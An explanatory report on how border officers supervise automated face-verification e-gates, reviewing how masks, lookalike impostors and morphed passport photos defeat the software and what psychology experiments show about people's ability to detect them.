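# Human supervision of automated face verification: whether guards notice spoofed faces

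## How face verification works, how it is spoofed and why a guard is posted beside it

Face verification is a one-to-one comparison in which software estimates whether a live picture of a face and a stored photo show the same person. Border agencies use it in e-gates, automated barriers that read the photo on a passport chip, photograph the traveller and compare the two images. Britain installed its first e-gates at Manchester and Stansted airports in 2008. By November 2026 it had more than 290 at 15 air and rail ports, according to the government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*. Border officers supervise the gates, and part of their job is to catch people whom the machine accepts by mistake, including some who set out to deceive it with a mask, a borrowed passport or a blended photo.

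### One crossing

Frontex, the European Union's border agency, describes the usual sequence in its *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), which it drew up with experts from ten countries. The traveller lays the photo page of the passport on a reader. The reader checks the printed security features and scans the lines of machine-readable characters, which supply the key that unlocks the chip. The gate then tests the chip's electronic security features. A pass means that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its photo since the passport office put it there.

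A companion volume, Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), describes how the software processes the camera's live video. It finds the face in a frame, crops the image to it and rotates the crop until the eyes are level. It may also grade the crops for quality and pass on the best one. It then compares that crop with the chip photo, which should take no more than a second. If they don't match, it tries again with new frames until it finds a match or a timer runs out.

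The comparison yields a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the algorithm rates the two images. If the score reaches a threshold the border agency has set in advance, the pair counts as a match, and the door opens provided the watchlist and other checks raise nothing. If no score reaches the threshold in time, the door stays shut and a display directs the traveller to an officer.

A newer system lets travellers pass through the gate without presenting a passport. Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates* reports that Manchester Airport tested it for three weeks in October 2025, using software to match faces against government databases. Eligible travellers can now use it at participating airports. The reference picture comes from a database instead of the passport, but the decision still depends on how closely the live face resembles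 it.

### The threshold and its two errors

A false accept happens when the system passes an impostor, meaning a person who uses an identity document that belongs to someone else. A false reject happens when it turns away the rightful holder. Each has a rate:

- false accept rate = false accepts ÷ attempts by impostors
- false reject rate = false rejects ÷ attempts by rightful holders

False rejects have ordinary causes. *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, a British government page for travellers, lists a changed appearance, leaving on a hat or glasses, and failing to keep looking at the screen until it turns green.

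For a given algorithm, moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a laboratory tests the system with 10,000 impostor attempts and 10,000 genuine ones. The counts are invented, but those in the middle row are exactly at the limits Frontex set in 2015.

| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
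| 70 | 10 (0.1%) | 500 (5%) |
| 80 | 1 (0.01%) | 1,500 (15%) |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 stops nine more impostors and sends another thousand honest people to a desk. A better algorithm reduces both kinds of error, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

A false accept rate of 0.1% means that the system wrongly accepts about one impostor in 1,000, but Frontex's definition normally assumes "passive" impostors, who make no effort to resemble anyone. To measure the rate at a working gate, Frontex recommends comparing each traveller's live face with the chip photos of the last ten passports the system handled and counting how many pairs score as matches. It asks for at least 30,000 comparisons, which takes about 3,000 travellers and, at a true rate of 0.1%, should produce about 30 false accepts. Because these pairs are strangers who happened to be near each other in a queue,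 the rate gives very little information about how often the system would accept someone who chose a passport because the photo looked like them, and none about how often it would accept someone wearing a mask.

### Three ways to pass as someone else

The simplest deception is to present a genuine passport that belongs to a lookalike, without wearing any disguise. The passport passes the document checks, and the camera captures a real, bare face. Only the face comparison can expose the impostor, and it fails if the resemblance is close enough. An observer sees an ordinary traveller who may look slightly different from their passport photo, as travellers often do.

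In the second case the passport is again genuine, but the person shows the camera something other than their own bare face. Engineers call this a spoof, or presentation attack. The person might hold up a printed photo or a phone screen, which would look odd to an observer in any arrivals hall. Or they might wear a hyper-realistic mask, a flexible full-face silicone mask made to pass for a real face. Whether observers notice such a mask has to be tested by experiment.

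A good spoof gets a high score because the algorithm measures how similar two images are. If a mask or print closely resembles the passport photo, the algorithm is working as designed when it gives a high score, and the machine reports a match. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor defence. In the table, raising it from 70 to 80 stops a thousand more honest travellers from crossing quickly, while a spoof that scores 90 still gets through.

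Presentation attack detection (PAD) automatically checks whether the camera is seeing a real, undisguised face. It may use special sensors or only software. Border documents often call it liveness detection or fake detection. "Liveness detection", the older name, fits a printed photo better than a mask, since the person inside a mask is alive and blinking. In 2015 Frontex recommended that gates include PAD, whereas the face comparison itself was mandatory. The same passage suggests giving the operator live video "for this purpose", so that the operator can also watch for spoofs. *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021*, by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported that British gates run an automated check of this kind.

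A morph is a passport photo blended from the faces of two people so that both can match it. The deception begins before anyone reaches the gate, when the passport office accepts the picture as a photo of the applicant. The passport's chip then passes every electronic test, because those tests show only that the photo is the one the office stored. When the second person arrives at the gate undisguised, their face resembles the chip photo and the comparison returns a match. Presentation attack detection (PAD) finds nothing because it examines the face in front of the camera, which is real. An observer at the gate sees an unremarkable traveller and, on the screen, an unremarkable photo.

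The officer's task therefore depends on the method. An officer could detect a mask or a print by judging whether the face is real, without seeing the passport. A lookalike or a morph involves a real face, so the officer can detect it only by comparing that face with the passport photo more accurately than the machine did.

### What each officer can see

*A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) presents the three officer roles at British ePassport gates as a way to mitigate the automation. Officers in these roles get very different views of a traveller's face.

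The roving officer works in front of the gates, watching the queue, and is the only one of the three who routinely sees travellers in person and up close before the machine has given a result. The Home Office created the role in 2015 to protect children, when it began testing the gates with 12- to 17-year-olds. Safeguarding is still the core of the job, although managers have since added immigration abuse, crime and counter-terrorism. A roving officer can stop someone to ask a few questions or look at the passport, but for most travellers in the queue has no photo to compare with the face.

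The monitoring officer supervises a bank of gates, mainly through a screen. At ports with more than five gates, the screen shows live video of up to ten gates at a time; until 2017 the limit was five. How much the officer can see directly depends on the hall. In a report quoted by the Jersey Evening Post, an earlier chief inspector, David Bolt, described officers at Stansted watching by computer from desks beyond the gates. When Neal's inspectors visited in 2023, the desks there also had a clear line of sight to the gates. Frontex recommends that the monitoring screen show the chip photo and the live photo together.

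Official documents describe the monitoring officer's job differently. The Home Office's *E-passport gates* (2019), the operating procedures for staff, states that the officer is "not a 'machine minder'" and must watch for people posing as eligible travellers. Yet *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021* lists three principal tasks for the role at the larger ports: make sure that one passenger at a time uses each gate, watch for watchlist alerts, and report faults. The list does not include comparing faces or looking for masks. The increase from five gates per officer to ten rested on the same narrower view of the job. According to the Home Office's own evaluation, officers could cover the extra gates by doing less at each one.

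The referrals officer sits at a passport desk and deals with the people the gates have turned away. This officer has the best conditions in the system for judging a face, because the traveller stands still, the passport is in the officer's hand, there is time for questions, and the desk has its own face-matching device. According to the guidance, up to 75% of rejections come from a failed face match, and officers should assume that any referred passenger may be an impostor. But the gate accepts a successful spoof, so the person wearing it reaches this desk only if a roving or monitoring officer sends them there.

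### The case for a person nearby

There is a good argument for supervision, because a person can notice things the software discards. A face matcher works on a level, still crop of the face. It doesn't use the neck, the hands, the gait, or whether the cheeks move when the person speaks. Somebody standing a few metres away can see all of these, as well as skin with the wrong sheen or a traveller who keeps turning from the camera. They can also ask a question and listen to the answer. Frontex wants operators to assess travellers by their actions and body language, and holds that unattended gates cannot reach an acceptable level of security. European law also gives border guards the duty of checking people at the border, so an official has to be watching. A person can respond to problems the designers didn't foresee, too. In 2023, inspectors at Stansted saw a monitoring officer spot an exit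 door stuck open and intercept the passenger.

Because the officer draws on different evidence, even a mediocre one could catch many of the masks that PAD misses. If PAD misses one mask in ten, the officer misses one in two, and their misses are independent, only one mask in twenty gets past both. But the misses may not be independent. A mask realistic enough to fool the software may well fool a person too, and an officer who already knows that the gate has reported a match is hardly making an independent judgment.

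A guard may also deter impostors. Someone planning to use another person's passport cannot tell how alert the officer will be, and may decide not to risk it. The Home Office emphasises this visible presence in public. A spokeswoman quoted in the Jersey Evening Post said that an officer is "always on hand" to monitor the gates and intervene. The guard's presence probably does deter crude attempts, but the effect is very hard to measure because people who stay away leave no record.

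For the officer to stop a person whom the machine has accepted, four things have to happen in order. The officer must look at that traveller, notice something wrong, doubt the machine's verdict, and act before the person is gone. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded:

P(stop) = P(look) × P(notice) × P(doubt) × P(act)

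If the chances of success at the four steps were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which are invented values but not especially low ones, their product would be about 0.19, and about four officers in five would let the impostor through. Strength at one step can't make up for weakness at another, so an officer who is excellent at recognising masks but looks closely at only one traveller in ten will stop at most one mask in ten.

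Whether an officer looks at each traveller's face depends partly on how much time they have. If a crossing takes 15 seconds, ten busy gates together let a traveller through every 1.5 seconds, and the officer supervising them also has to deal with watchlist alerts and faults. Whether the officer notices a fake depends on how convincing it is and how good people are at judging faces.

Doubting a match is difficult in a different way, because the officer must trust their unease over a system that is usually right. No routine step requires the officer to consider whether a match is wrong. At small ports, the monitoring officer receives a message to authorise each child who uses a gate, but the door opens without this approval for an adult whose face matches. The Home Office procedures also assure monitoring officers that they will not be held responsible for the gate system's errors. This is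 fair to staff, but it may make it easier for them to accept the system's result without questioning it.

Officers can act on a suspicion only if they have the power to overrule the gate. British officers can reject a traveller during the check, or stop one the gate has already accepted and send that person to the referrals desk. They have to act quickly, on a suspicion they may not be able to put into words, and usually without leaving the monitoring station. Frontex forbids operators to leave active gates except in an emergency, so an officer who suspects a traveller often needs a colleague to go and stop them.

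## Whether people notice a realistic mask

An officer looking at a traveller in a hyper-realistic mask still has to notice that something is wrong, and psychologists have run a series of experiments to test whether people do. These masks cover the whole head and neck, and the collar hides the edge. The wearer's own eyes show through, and the silicone moves when the head turns or the jaw opens. Most of the experiments come from a circle of researchers around Rob Jenkins at the University of York, and some photos appear in more than one paper, so the studies are less independent than they might seem.

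### Photographs

Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, first showed 60 students at York pictures of 20 faces on a screen, one at a time. Nineteen were real faces and one was a person in a mask. The students guessed each person's age and rated how trustworthy, dominant and attractive the person looked, with no time limit. The experimenters then asked what the students had thought of the faces and whether they had noticed anything unusual about any of them. No student used the word "mask" in either answer, although 38 of the 60 said afterwards that they had already known such masks existed.

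For the third question, the experimenters told the students that half the participants had seen at least one mask and half had seen none, then asked which group they thought they were in. In fact, everyone had seen one. Only 22% chose the mask group, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so most apparently believed they had seen only real faces. Finally, the experimenters admitted that there had been a mask, showed the students all 20 photos together and asked them to find it. This time 70% picked it out, but the students also picked an average of 2.5 real faces each, so only about one in five of their choices was correct.

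Sixty students at Kyoto University did the same test with the same Western faces. Again nobody mentioned a mask, and 33% guessed that they were in the mask group. About 45% found the mask in the final array, compared with 70% in York. The other-race effect, the well-documented tendency to be worse at telling apart faces from other ethnic groups, could explain the difference. But the two groups also differed in what they knew about such masks, which only three of the Kyoto students had heard of. Among students who had not heard of them, 55% in York and 47% in Kyoto found the mask, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

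### A stranger on a bench

Photos leave out depth and movement, so the same team tested the masks outdoors. A man sat on a bench in a university courtyard, in York or Kyoto, wearing a hyper-realistic mask, an obvious party mask or no mask. The experimenters stopped 407 passers-by about 5 or 20 m from him (a later paper gives the longer distance as 10 m) and asked for the same ratings of trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. They then had each person turn away from the bench and asked about the man.

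Of the 160 people who looked at a hyper-realistic mask, two mentioned a mask when asked what they had thought of the man wearing it. Three more did so when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. All five were among the 82 viewers standing 5 m away (6%). None of the 78 viewers at 20 m mentioned a mask.

These figures somewhat exaggerate how often people fail to notice a realistic mask, as the results for the party masks show. One party mask was a plain green Halloween-style mask that no one could have mistaken for a real face. Yet about half of the people who had just looked at a party mask did not use the word "mask" when asked what they thought of the person. People answer an open question like this with what they think is worth mentioning, not everything they saw. The two mentions in 160 should therefore be compared with a ceiling of roughly 45% rather than 100%, which still leaves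 a very large gap.

When asked whether the man had been wearing a mask, 42.5% of people who had seen the hyper-realistic mask said yes, compared with 96.5% for the party masks and 8.6% for the bare face. So people did notice something, since they reported a mask about five times as often for the realistic mask as for the bare face. But they also suspected some real faces, especially those of another ethnic group. At 5 m, 2.5% of viewers said that a real face of their own ethnic group was a mask, compared with 22.5% for a real face of the other group. Sanders and colleagues suspect that this was because a Western face is unusual on a Kyoto campus, and people took the question about masks as an explanation for seeing one there. At a border, a bias like this would make officers more likely to suspect honest travellers who don't look like them.

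### A mock passport check

Officers usually check passports from one or two metres away, though they might watch a queue from about five. *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) came closest to those passport-checking conditions. On one evening at the London Science Museum, 54 visitors took turns as passport officers at a desk 2 m from a seated traveller. The traveller wore a mask of a young man's face and had hand luggage to support his cover story about returning from Spain. He stayed in view throughout, and nobody had to hurry.

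Each visitor first decided whether the photo in a passport showed the traveller. When the photo showed him in the same mask, 82% accepted it, compared with 8% when it showed a real stranger who looked similar. The second case is like using a stolen passport, but the 8% is only about two of roughly 26 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 25%. The researchers had picked the stranger's photo from an existing database, and they point out that a fraudster might find a closer match and be accepted more often. Few people in either group gave any sign of having noticed a mask, so most of those who refused the stranger's passport must have done so because the two faces looked different.

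The researchers asked about the mask on three pages. On the first, they asked whether there was "any other reason" to refuse the traveller entry, and seven visitors (13%) mentioned a mask. The second page had a checklist of five suspicions, including that he had disguised his appearance. The researchers counted five of the remaining 47 visitors (11%) as detecting the disguise at this stage, bringing the total to 12 of 54 (22%). On the third page, they described mask fraud, explained that the traveller would spend half the evening as a law-abiding passenger and half as a fraudster in a hyper-realistic mask, and asked whether he was wearing the mask at that moment. Looking at him as they answered, 90% of visitors said yes and 10% said no.

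| Who looked at what | Mentioned a mask unprompted | After a hint, in total | Said "mask" when asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| York students, photos | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Kyoto students, photos | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Passers-by, 5 or 20 m | 1% | 3% | 43% |
| Museum visitors, 2 m | 13% | 22% | 90% |

The 90% is probably less reassuring than it looks, because no visitor saw the traveller without a mask. We don't know how many would have said "mask" about his bare face after reading about masked fraudsters and working through a list of reasons to distrust him. If one in ten would have, the visitors were very good at spotting the mask, but if six in ten would have, much of the 90% was suspicion. The courtyard experiment had a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, but that rate can't be assumed to apply here because the question in that experiment was far less leading. Most of the visitors who said "mask"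 pointed to a particular feature of the face, although Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that people are good at finding reasons for a judgment they have already made.

The paper's table of checklist responses shows that 36% of visitors ticked "disguised appearance", but the text reports only 11% as detections and does not explain the difference. All five percentages in the table work out exactly if the base is the 47 visitors who had not mentioned a mask on the first page, which would mean that 17 people ticked the box and the researchers counted only five of them. The percentages also fit a base of 53 (everyone, with one response missing), in which case at least seven people ticked the box without being counted. The checklist also asked visitors to explain their ticks in writing, so the researchers most likely counted only those who described a disguise. Counting all 17 as detections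 would raise the total from 22% to 44%. That would be generous, because the list encouraged ticking (66% also doubted the purpose of the trip and 55% wanted the luggage searched for drugs). Still, an officer who thinks a traveller is disguised has reason enough to stop him, whatever the officer writes down afterwards, so 22% may understate how many people notice a mask after a hint.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to real officers. The study used one mask, worn by one man, and the researchers claim only an "existence proof" that an artificial face can survive scrutiny at close range. A better or worse mask would have given different results. The visitors were members of the public with an average age of 28. Border officers look at real faces from this distance all day, which might make an abnormal one stand out. But few have probably seen a hyper-realistic mask on the job, and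 experience does little to improve the related skill of matching faces to photos. The visitors also could not question the traveller, as an officer at a desk would.

### Why being told to look matters so much

The traveller's face did not change between the first page and the third. What changed was how likely a mask seemed. A face can look slightly odd for many reasons, and outside an experiment a silicone mask is about the least probable of them. In terms of odds:

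odds of a mask after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose that a face looks 20 times more typical of a mask than of real skin. Someone who thinks that one traveller in 100,000 wears a mask should put the odds of a mask at about 1 to 5,000 and conclude that the traveller has unusual skin. Someone who has just read that half of travellers wear masks should put the odds at 20 to 1. The numbers are invented, and people at passport desks don't calculate these odds, but the example shows how a viewer can notice that a face looks odd and reasonably dismiss it. This also fits the behaviour of the York students, most of whom knew about such masks but none of whom thought to mention one.

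Robertson, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of hyper-realistic face masks*, measured the effect of a briefing by showing people the same photos before and after it. They placed 36 faces, 12 of them masked, in a picture of a border checkpoint and asked 568 people to play the officer. In the first round, participants flagged anyone who looked suspicious, without being told about masks. They then read about mask fraud, saw example pictures and sorted the same photos into masks and real faces. The table gives the results for 173 students with ordinary face-recognition ability and 157 super-recognisers, who score near the top on face-recognition tests.

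| Group and task | Masked faces flagged | Real faces flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, anything suspicious | 47% | 11% | 1.28 |
| Students, masks | 80% | 13% | 2.20 |
| Super-recognisers, anything suspicious | 72% | 14% | 1.94 |
| Super-recognisers, masks | 89% | 5% | 3.02 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they raise an alarm (their criterion). Both come from the hit rate, here the share of masked faces flagged, and the false-alarm rate, the share of real faces flagged:

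- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. A hit rate of 84% with a false alarm rate of 16% gives a d′ of about 2. A high c means the person wants strong evidence.

After the briefing, the students' hits rose by 33 points, while their false alarms barely moved, from 11% to 13%. They lowered their criterion, from 0.74 to about 0.14 (calculated from the group averages), but they also got better at telling masks from faces. If they had only become readier to raise an alarm, they would have flagged many more real faces as well. They may have improved partly because "suspicious" is a poor instruction. In the first round, when participants correctly flagged a masked face, only 16% of their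 explanations used the word "mask". Others wrote that the person looked angry or seemed to have taken drugs. Two things weaken the comparison. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so they had already seen the photos by the second round, and the question had changed from suspicion in general to masks in particular.

A supervised border could not operate with false alarms at any of these rates. Ten busy gates can let through 2,400 travellers an hour, and an officer who flagged 11% of honest ones would stop 264 people an hour. If the officer could stop only one honest traveller in 1,000, the simplest version of signal detection theory predicts that an officer with a d′ of 1.28 would catch less than 4% of masks. An officer with the briefed students' d′ of 2.20 would catch about 19%, and one with the briefed super-recognisers' 3.02 about 47%. These are only rough estimates, because they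 extend the theory far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it for this task. They do suggest that hit rates from an experiment in which a third of the faces are masked are far too optimistic for an arrivals hall.

Embarrassment may also keep people quiet, because it is awkward to stare at a stranger and even more awkward to say that his face is fake. In *More human than human*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using photos. They showed participants a real face and a mask side by side and asked which person was wearing the mask. Participants knew that every pair contained a mask, and guessing would have produced a 50% error rate.

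People saw pairs of pictures, each showing a real face beside a mask, and had to pick the mask. When the pictures disappeared after half a second, they chose the real face in 33% of the pairs with hyper-realistic masks. A second group of 120 people had unlimited time and still got about 20% of these pairs wrong. With party masks, the error rates were 1% or 2%. Some reports presented the 20% as a share of people rather than of judgments, including BBC Science Focus' *One-fifth of people fooled by hyper-realistic masks, study finds*.

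With no time limit, correct answers on the difficult pairs took a little over two seconds on average, longer than the second and a half between travellers at ten busy gates. An officer there also has no second face to compare and cannot assume that a mask is present. The courtyard study had left open whether people are worse at telling masks from faces across ethnic groups or only quicker to suspect a real face. This experiment showed that they are somewhat worse. Every pair contained exactly one mask, so a general readiness to say "mask" could not affect the score. With half a second to look, people were slower with faces from the other ethnic group but not reliably less accurate. With unlimited time, they made about five percentage points more errors on the realistic masks.

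### Good and bad detectors

People vary widely in how well they detect realistic masks. In *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection*, Sanders and Jenkins (2018) asked 30 people to sort 148 photos into masks and real faces, and told them that half were masks. Half of those masks were party masks. On average, participants identified 98% of the party masks but only 40% of the realistic ones, and individual scores on the realistic masks ranged from 5% to 100%. The researchers then replaced the party masks with more realistic ones and tested 30 new people. Average detection rose to 74%, with scores between 43% and 91%.

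The realistic masks were easier to spot without the party masks, probably because the party masks had taught the first group what a mask looked like, and the realistic ones looked like faces by comparison. An officer who thinks of a spoof as a printed photo or a phone held up to the camera could miss a realistic mask for the same reason. Training with crude examples might even make officers worse at spotting realistic masks, though none of these studies tested that.

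To find out what the good detectors were looking at, Sanders and Jenkins averaged all the mask photos into one picture and all the real faces into another, then subtracted one from the other. The two differed most around the eyes. They then did the same with the photos that participants had called masks and those they had called faces, to see which differences people had followed. In a narrow strip just below the eyes, the choices of the six best participants tracked the true difference closely (a correlation of 0.95), while those of the six worst tracked it much less closely (0.59). With only six people in each group, this finding needs further research before it is taught as a rule.

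Other evidence about cues is more scattered. The museum visitors who said "mask" named features all over the face. When the 2024 study asked participants to click on whatever gave a mask away, they favoured the eyes, nose and mouth. The super-recognisers mentioned waxy or over-smooth skin, a blank expression and features that were too symmetrical. By then participants knew they were looking only at masks, so the study did not test whether real faces would have drawn the same complaints, though many tired travellers also have blank expressions.

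In the same study, super-recognisers were clearly better than ordinary participants at spotting masks, both before and after the briefing. Knowing about such masks beforehand helped too. In the first round, super-recognisers who had heard of them reached a d′ of 2.21, against 1.69 for those who had not. The museum study had found no sign of a link between recognising faces and spotting masks, but its groups were far smaller and it used only one mask. The 12 visitors who noticed the mask on the first or second page averaged 83% on a standard face-matching test, and the other 42 averaged 81%. The published paper suggests that the two skills may be separate. The tracked edits in Robertson and colleagues' accepted manuscript include a justified caution that the groups were small and unequal and that more research was needed, but the published version leaves it out.

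That result may not apply at an airport. The test used still photos, so nobody has shown that super-recognisers keep their advantage with a live person walking past. The researchers also collected their mask pictures in 2016, and masks on sale have become more sophisticated since.

### Masks outside the laboratory

The best-known case at a border involved a flight from Hong Kong to Canada in 2010. Robertson and colleagues, citing a CNN report, describe a young Asian man who wore a mask of an elderly white man whose passport he had stolen. He passed several identity checks at Hong Kong airport and boarded the plane. After he took the mask off during the flight, a fellow passenger noticed that his face had changed, rather than anything about the mask itself, and told the crew. Robertson and colleagues don't say which checks were passport inspections and which were glances at a document at the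 boarding gate, so it is unclear how closely anyone looked. They also don't mention an e-gate.

In a second case, fraudsters used a silicone mask to impersonate a French defence minister in video calls and took about 80 million euros from their victims. Many of them must have known the minister's face from the news. But they saw the impostor as a small picture on a screen, which is also how a monitoring officer sees most travellers.

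In the United States, a white man robbed several banks while wearing a mask of a black man's face. The police arrested a black man who resembled the mask, and six of seven bank tellers picked him out of a photo line-up. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Being fooled (or not) by Hyperrealistic masks*, even the innocent man's mother mistook the robber in the surveillance pictures for her son. He went free after the robber's girlfriend told the police about the mask.

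*Realistic Masks in the Real World*, a 2021 chapter by Sanders and Jenkins, lists 41 criminal cases between 2009 and 2019 and attributes failures to notice the masks mainly to their realism rather than to careless witnesses. Yet Robertson and colleagues report in the 2024 study that witnesses noticed the mask during the crime in 56% of these cases, far more than the 1% in the courtyard or the 13% in the museum. Most of the crimes were robberies, and a person being robbed has good reason to study the robber's face and suspect a disguise. The list also leaves out masks that nobody ever discovered, which biases the figure upwards. Someone crossing a border in a mask is more likely to go undiscovered than someone robbing a bank.

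The *Boelter Complaint*, Minnesota's criminal complaint against Vance Boelter, alleges that in June 2025 he came to a state legislator's door at night in a mask and a police-style vest, announced himself as a police officer and shot two people. A federal prosecutor, quoted in ABC7's *Chilling details emerge in Minnesota lawmaker shootings*, called the mask "hyper-realistic". The person who phoned for help described "a masked person", so somebody in the house had recognised it as a mask, but the call came after the shooting and doesn't show that anyone had realised when the door opened. Later that night, according to KRDO, a police officer pulled up beside a man now thought to have been Boelter, took him for a colleague, got no reply and drove on. This is weak evidence about masks, because the officer expected to find another officer there and the man was sitting in something that looked like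 a squad car.

Officers do catch people in cruder disguises. India Today NE's *24-year-old man disguised as senior citizen caught at Delhi airport* describes a man with his hair and beard dyed white who tried to board a flight to Canada in 2024 with a 67-year-old's passport. Examining him up close, security officers noticed that his voice and skin were too young. ta3's *Dvojica na letisku hrala dokonalú rodinu* (2026) reports that in August border guards at Warsaw airport stopped a man carrying someone else's passport after they saw that he had stuck his ears to his head. Neither man wore a mask, and both met officers face to face, whereas a traveller can go through an e-gate without speaking to anyone.

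## Whether officers notice an impostor or a blended passport photo

An impostor with no disguise has no odd skin or stiff expression for an officer to notice, so the officer can only compare the live face with the passport photo. According to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, impostors with genuine passports are a key enabler of organised crime at the British border, but nobody knows how many there are. Psychologists have measured how often people miss an impostor, usually by asking them whether two faces belong to the same person, with no help from software.

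### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

People tend to overrate their skill with faces because they mostly use it on people they know. They can usually recognize a friend in a badly lit photo because they have seen that friend from many angles and in many moods. An officer checking a stranger has only one small photo and can't know how much that face changes with the light, the camera or age.

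*Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* describes an experiment in which 20 people sorted 40 photos into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. The photos showed only two people, 20 times each. No participant made the two correct piles. The median was 7.5 piles, and one participant made 16. People who already knew the two faces sorted the photos almost perfectly.

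People also make the opposite mistake and judge photos of two different people to be of the same person. The trade-off between the two errors is the same for officers as for the gate, except that officers set their threshold by judgment. A passport photo may be nearly ten years old, so officers who refused everyone who had changed a little would turn away many rightful holders. Accepting large changes, however, also means accepting impostors who differ from the photo by as much.

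Researchers usually measure face-matching skill with the Glasgow Face Matching Test. Its short version shows 40 pairs of full-face photos, half of them matches. The two photos in a matching pair are taken minutes apart with different cameras. Members of the public average about 81%, where guessing would give 50%, in conditions much easier than an airport's. *GFMT2* (White, Guilbert and Varela, 2022) introduced a harder version with varied poses, expressions and camera distances. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (January 2026) reviews the evidence and puts typical error rates at 10% to 20% in ideal conditions, even among people who match faces for a living. Errors are more common with old or poor photos, faces from another ethnic group and time pressure.

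### Passport officers and other professionals

The best-known test of professionals took place at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 officers sat at their desks while 34 students came round with numbered cards. Each officer typed in the student's number and had ten seconds to compare the student with the photo that appeared on a laptop. About half the photos showed someone else. The students couldn't see the screen, so they didn't know when they were impostors and couldn't give themselves away by looking nervous.

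The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the impostors' photos and wrongly refused 6% of the valid ones. The test was in some ways easier than their job, because the photos were only a few days old and the experimenters picked each impostor's photo from a very varied group of just 17 students of the same sex. But an officer at a real counter can take longer and ask questions.

Experience made no measurable difference to the officers' performance, although they ranged from recent recruits to people with over twenty years in the job, and averaged more than eight. White and colleagues suggest that this is because officers rarely learn whether a decision was right. An officer who accepts an impostor will not normally find out, and so cannot learn from the mistake.

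The live test had no student group, so the finding that officers were no better than students comes from a separate test two years later, in which 27 officers and 38 students judged 84 pairs of photos. Together, the two groups recognised 71% of the matches and 89% of the mismatches. The officers took much longer to answer and did slightly better in only one condition, matching a new photo to the same person's official ID. That condition is probably the closest to their daily work, but it measures skill at accepting the rightful holder. The two groups were about equally good at noticing that two photos showed different people. On the Glasgow test, 30 officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the public. Individual scores varied widely across all these tests, with some officers making no mistakes and others scoring below 70%.

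These officers issued passports, and border officers might differ, but other occupations show the same pattern. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, gave 30 pairs of photos to 848 American notaries, who must check people's identity before witnessing their signatures, 67 bank employees and 35 students. With correctly spotted mismatches counted as hits, average sensitivity (d′) was 1.70 for the notaries, 1.77 for the bank staff and 1.87 for the students, and the groups did not differ reliably. Neither years of service nor the number of identity checks per week made a difference.

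Accuracy fell with age, which could have hidden a benefit of experience, since older people have usually worked for longer. Papesh therefore compared professionals aged 30 to 50 who checked identities often, rarely or never, and again found no difference. The effect of age was also small, with correlations of about −0.13, meaning that age explained less than 2% of the variation between people. The notaries had no formal training in comparing faces, so the study tested the effect of practice rather than training.

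Passport officers do far worse when software has first picked out the most similar strangers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers checked lists of faces that a search program had found for each passport application. They made errors on about half the lists and did no better than untrained students, although they handled an average of 60 such lists a day at work. Searching a list is a different task from face verification, but an officer behind an e-gate has a similar problem, because the impostors the gate accepts are the ones who look most like the photo. The 14% from Sydney therefore probably understates how many of these impostors an officer would miss.

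### Examiners and super-recognisers

Forensic facial examiners and super-recognisers are clearly better than other people at comparing faces. Examiners are professionally trained and compare faces for police investigations and identity fraud cases, while super-recognisers may have had no training. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave both groups 20 difficult pairs of faces from an annual test for forensic laboratories. Each person rated every pair on an 11-point scale from "different people" to "same person". The accuracy score is the probability that a randomly chosen match gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen mismatch, so guessing would give 50%.

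| Who took the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Novices (students and police officers) | 76.2% |
| Super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners, working alone | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as a team | 97.4% |

The difference between examiners and super-recognisers is small enough to be due to chance, but the examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. On another test, examiners beat students when they had 30 seconds for each pair but not when they had two seconds. Seven super-recognisers did very well even with two seconds.

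An examiner's skill would therefore be of little use to someone watching ten e-gates, where a traveller may pass every second and a half, but it would suit the referrals desk better. Super-recognisers are quick enough, but Towler and colleagues found that they leaned towards answering "same person" and that many of their errors were wrong matches made with great confidence. The examiners never made a wrong match with such high confidence. A wrong match at a border lets an impostor through, and in police work it could lead to an innocent person being accused.

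### Blended photos

A passport with a morphed photo is a genuine document, like a borrowed passport, but the photo also contains features of the traveller's own face. This removes most of the differences an officer could use to detect an ordinary impostor. The remaining differences may look like those between an honest traveller and an old photo, which officers routinely have to accept.

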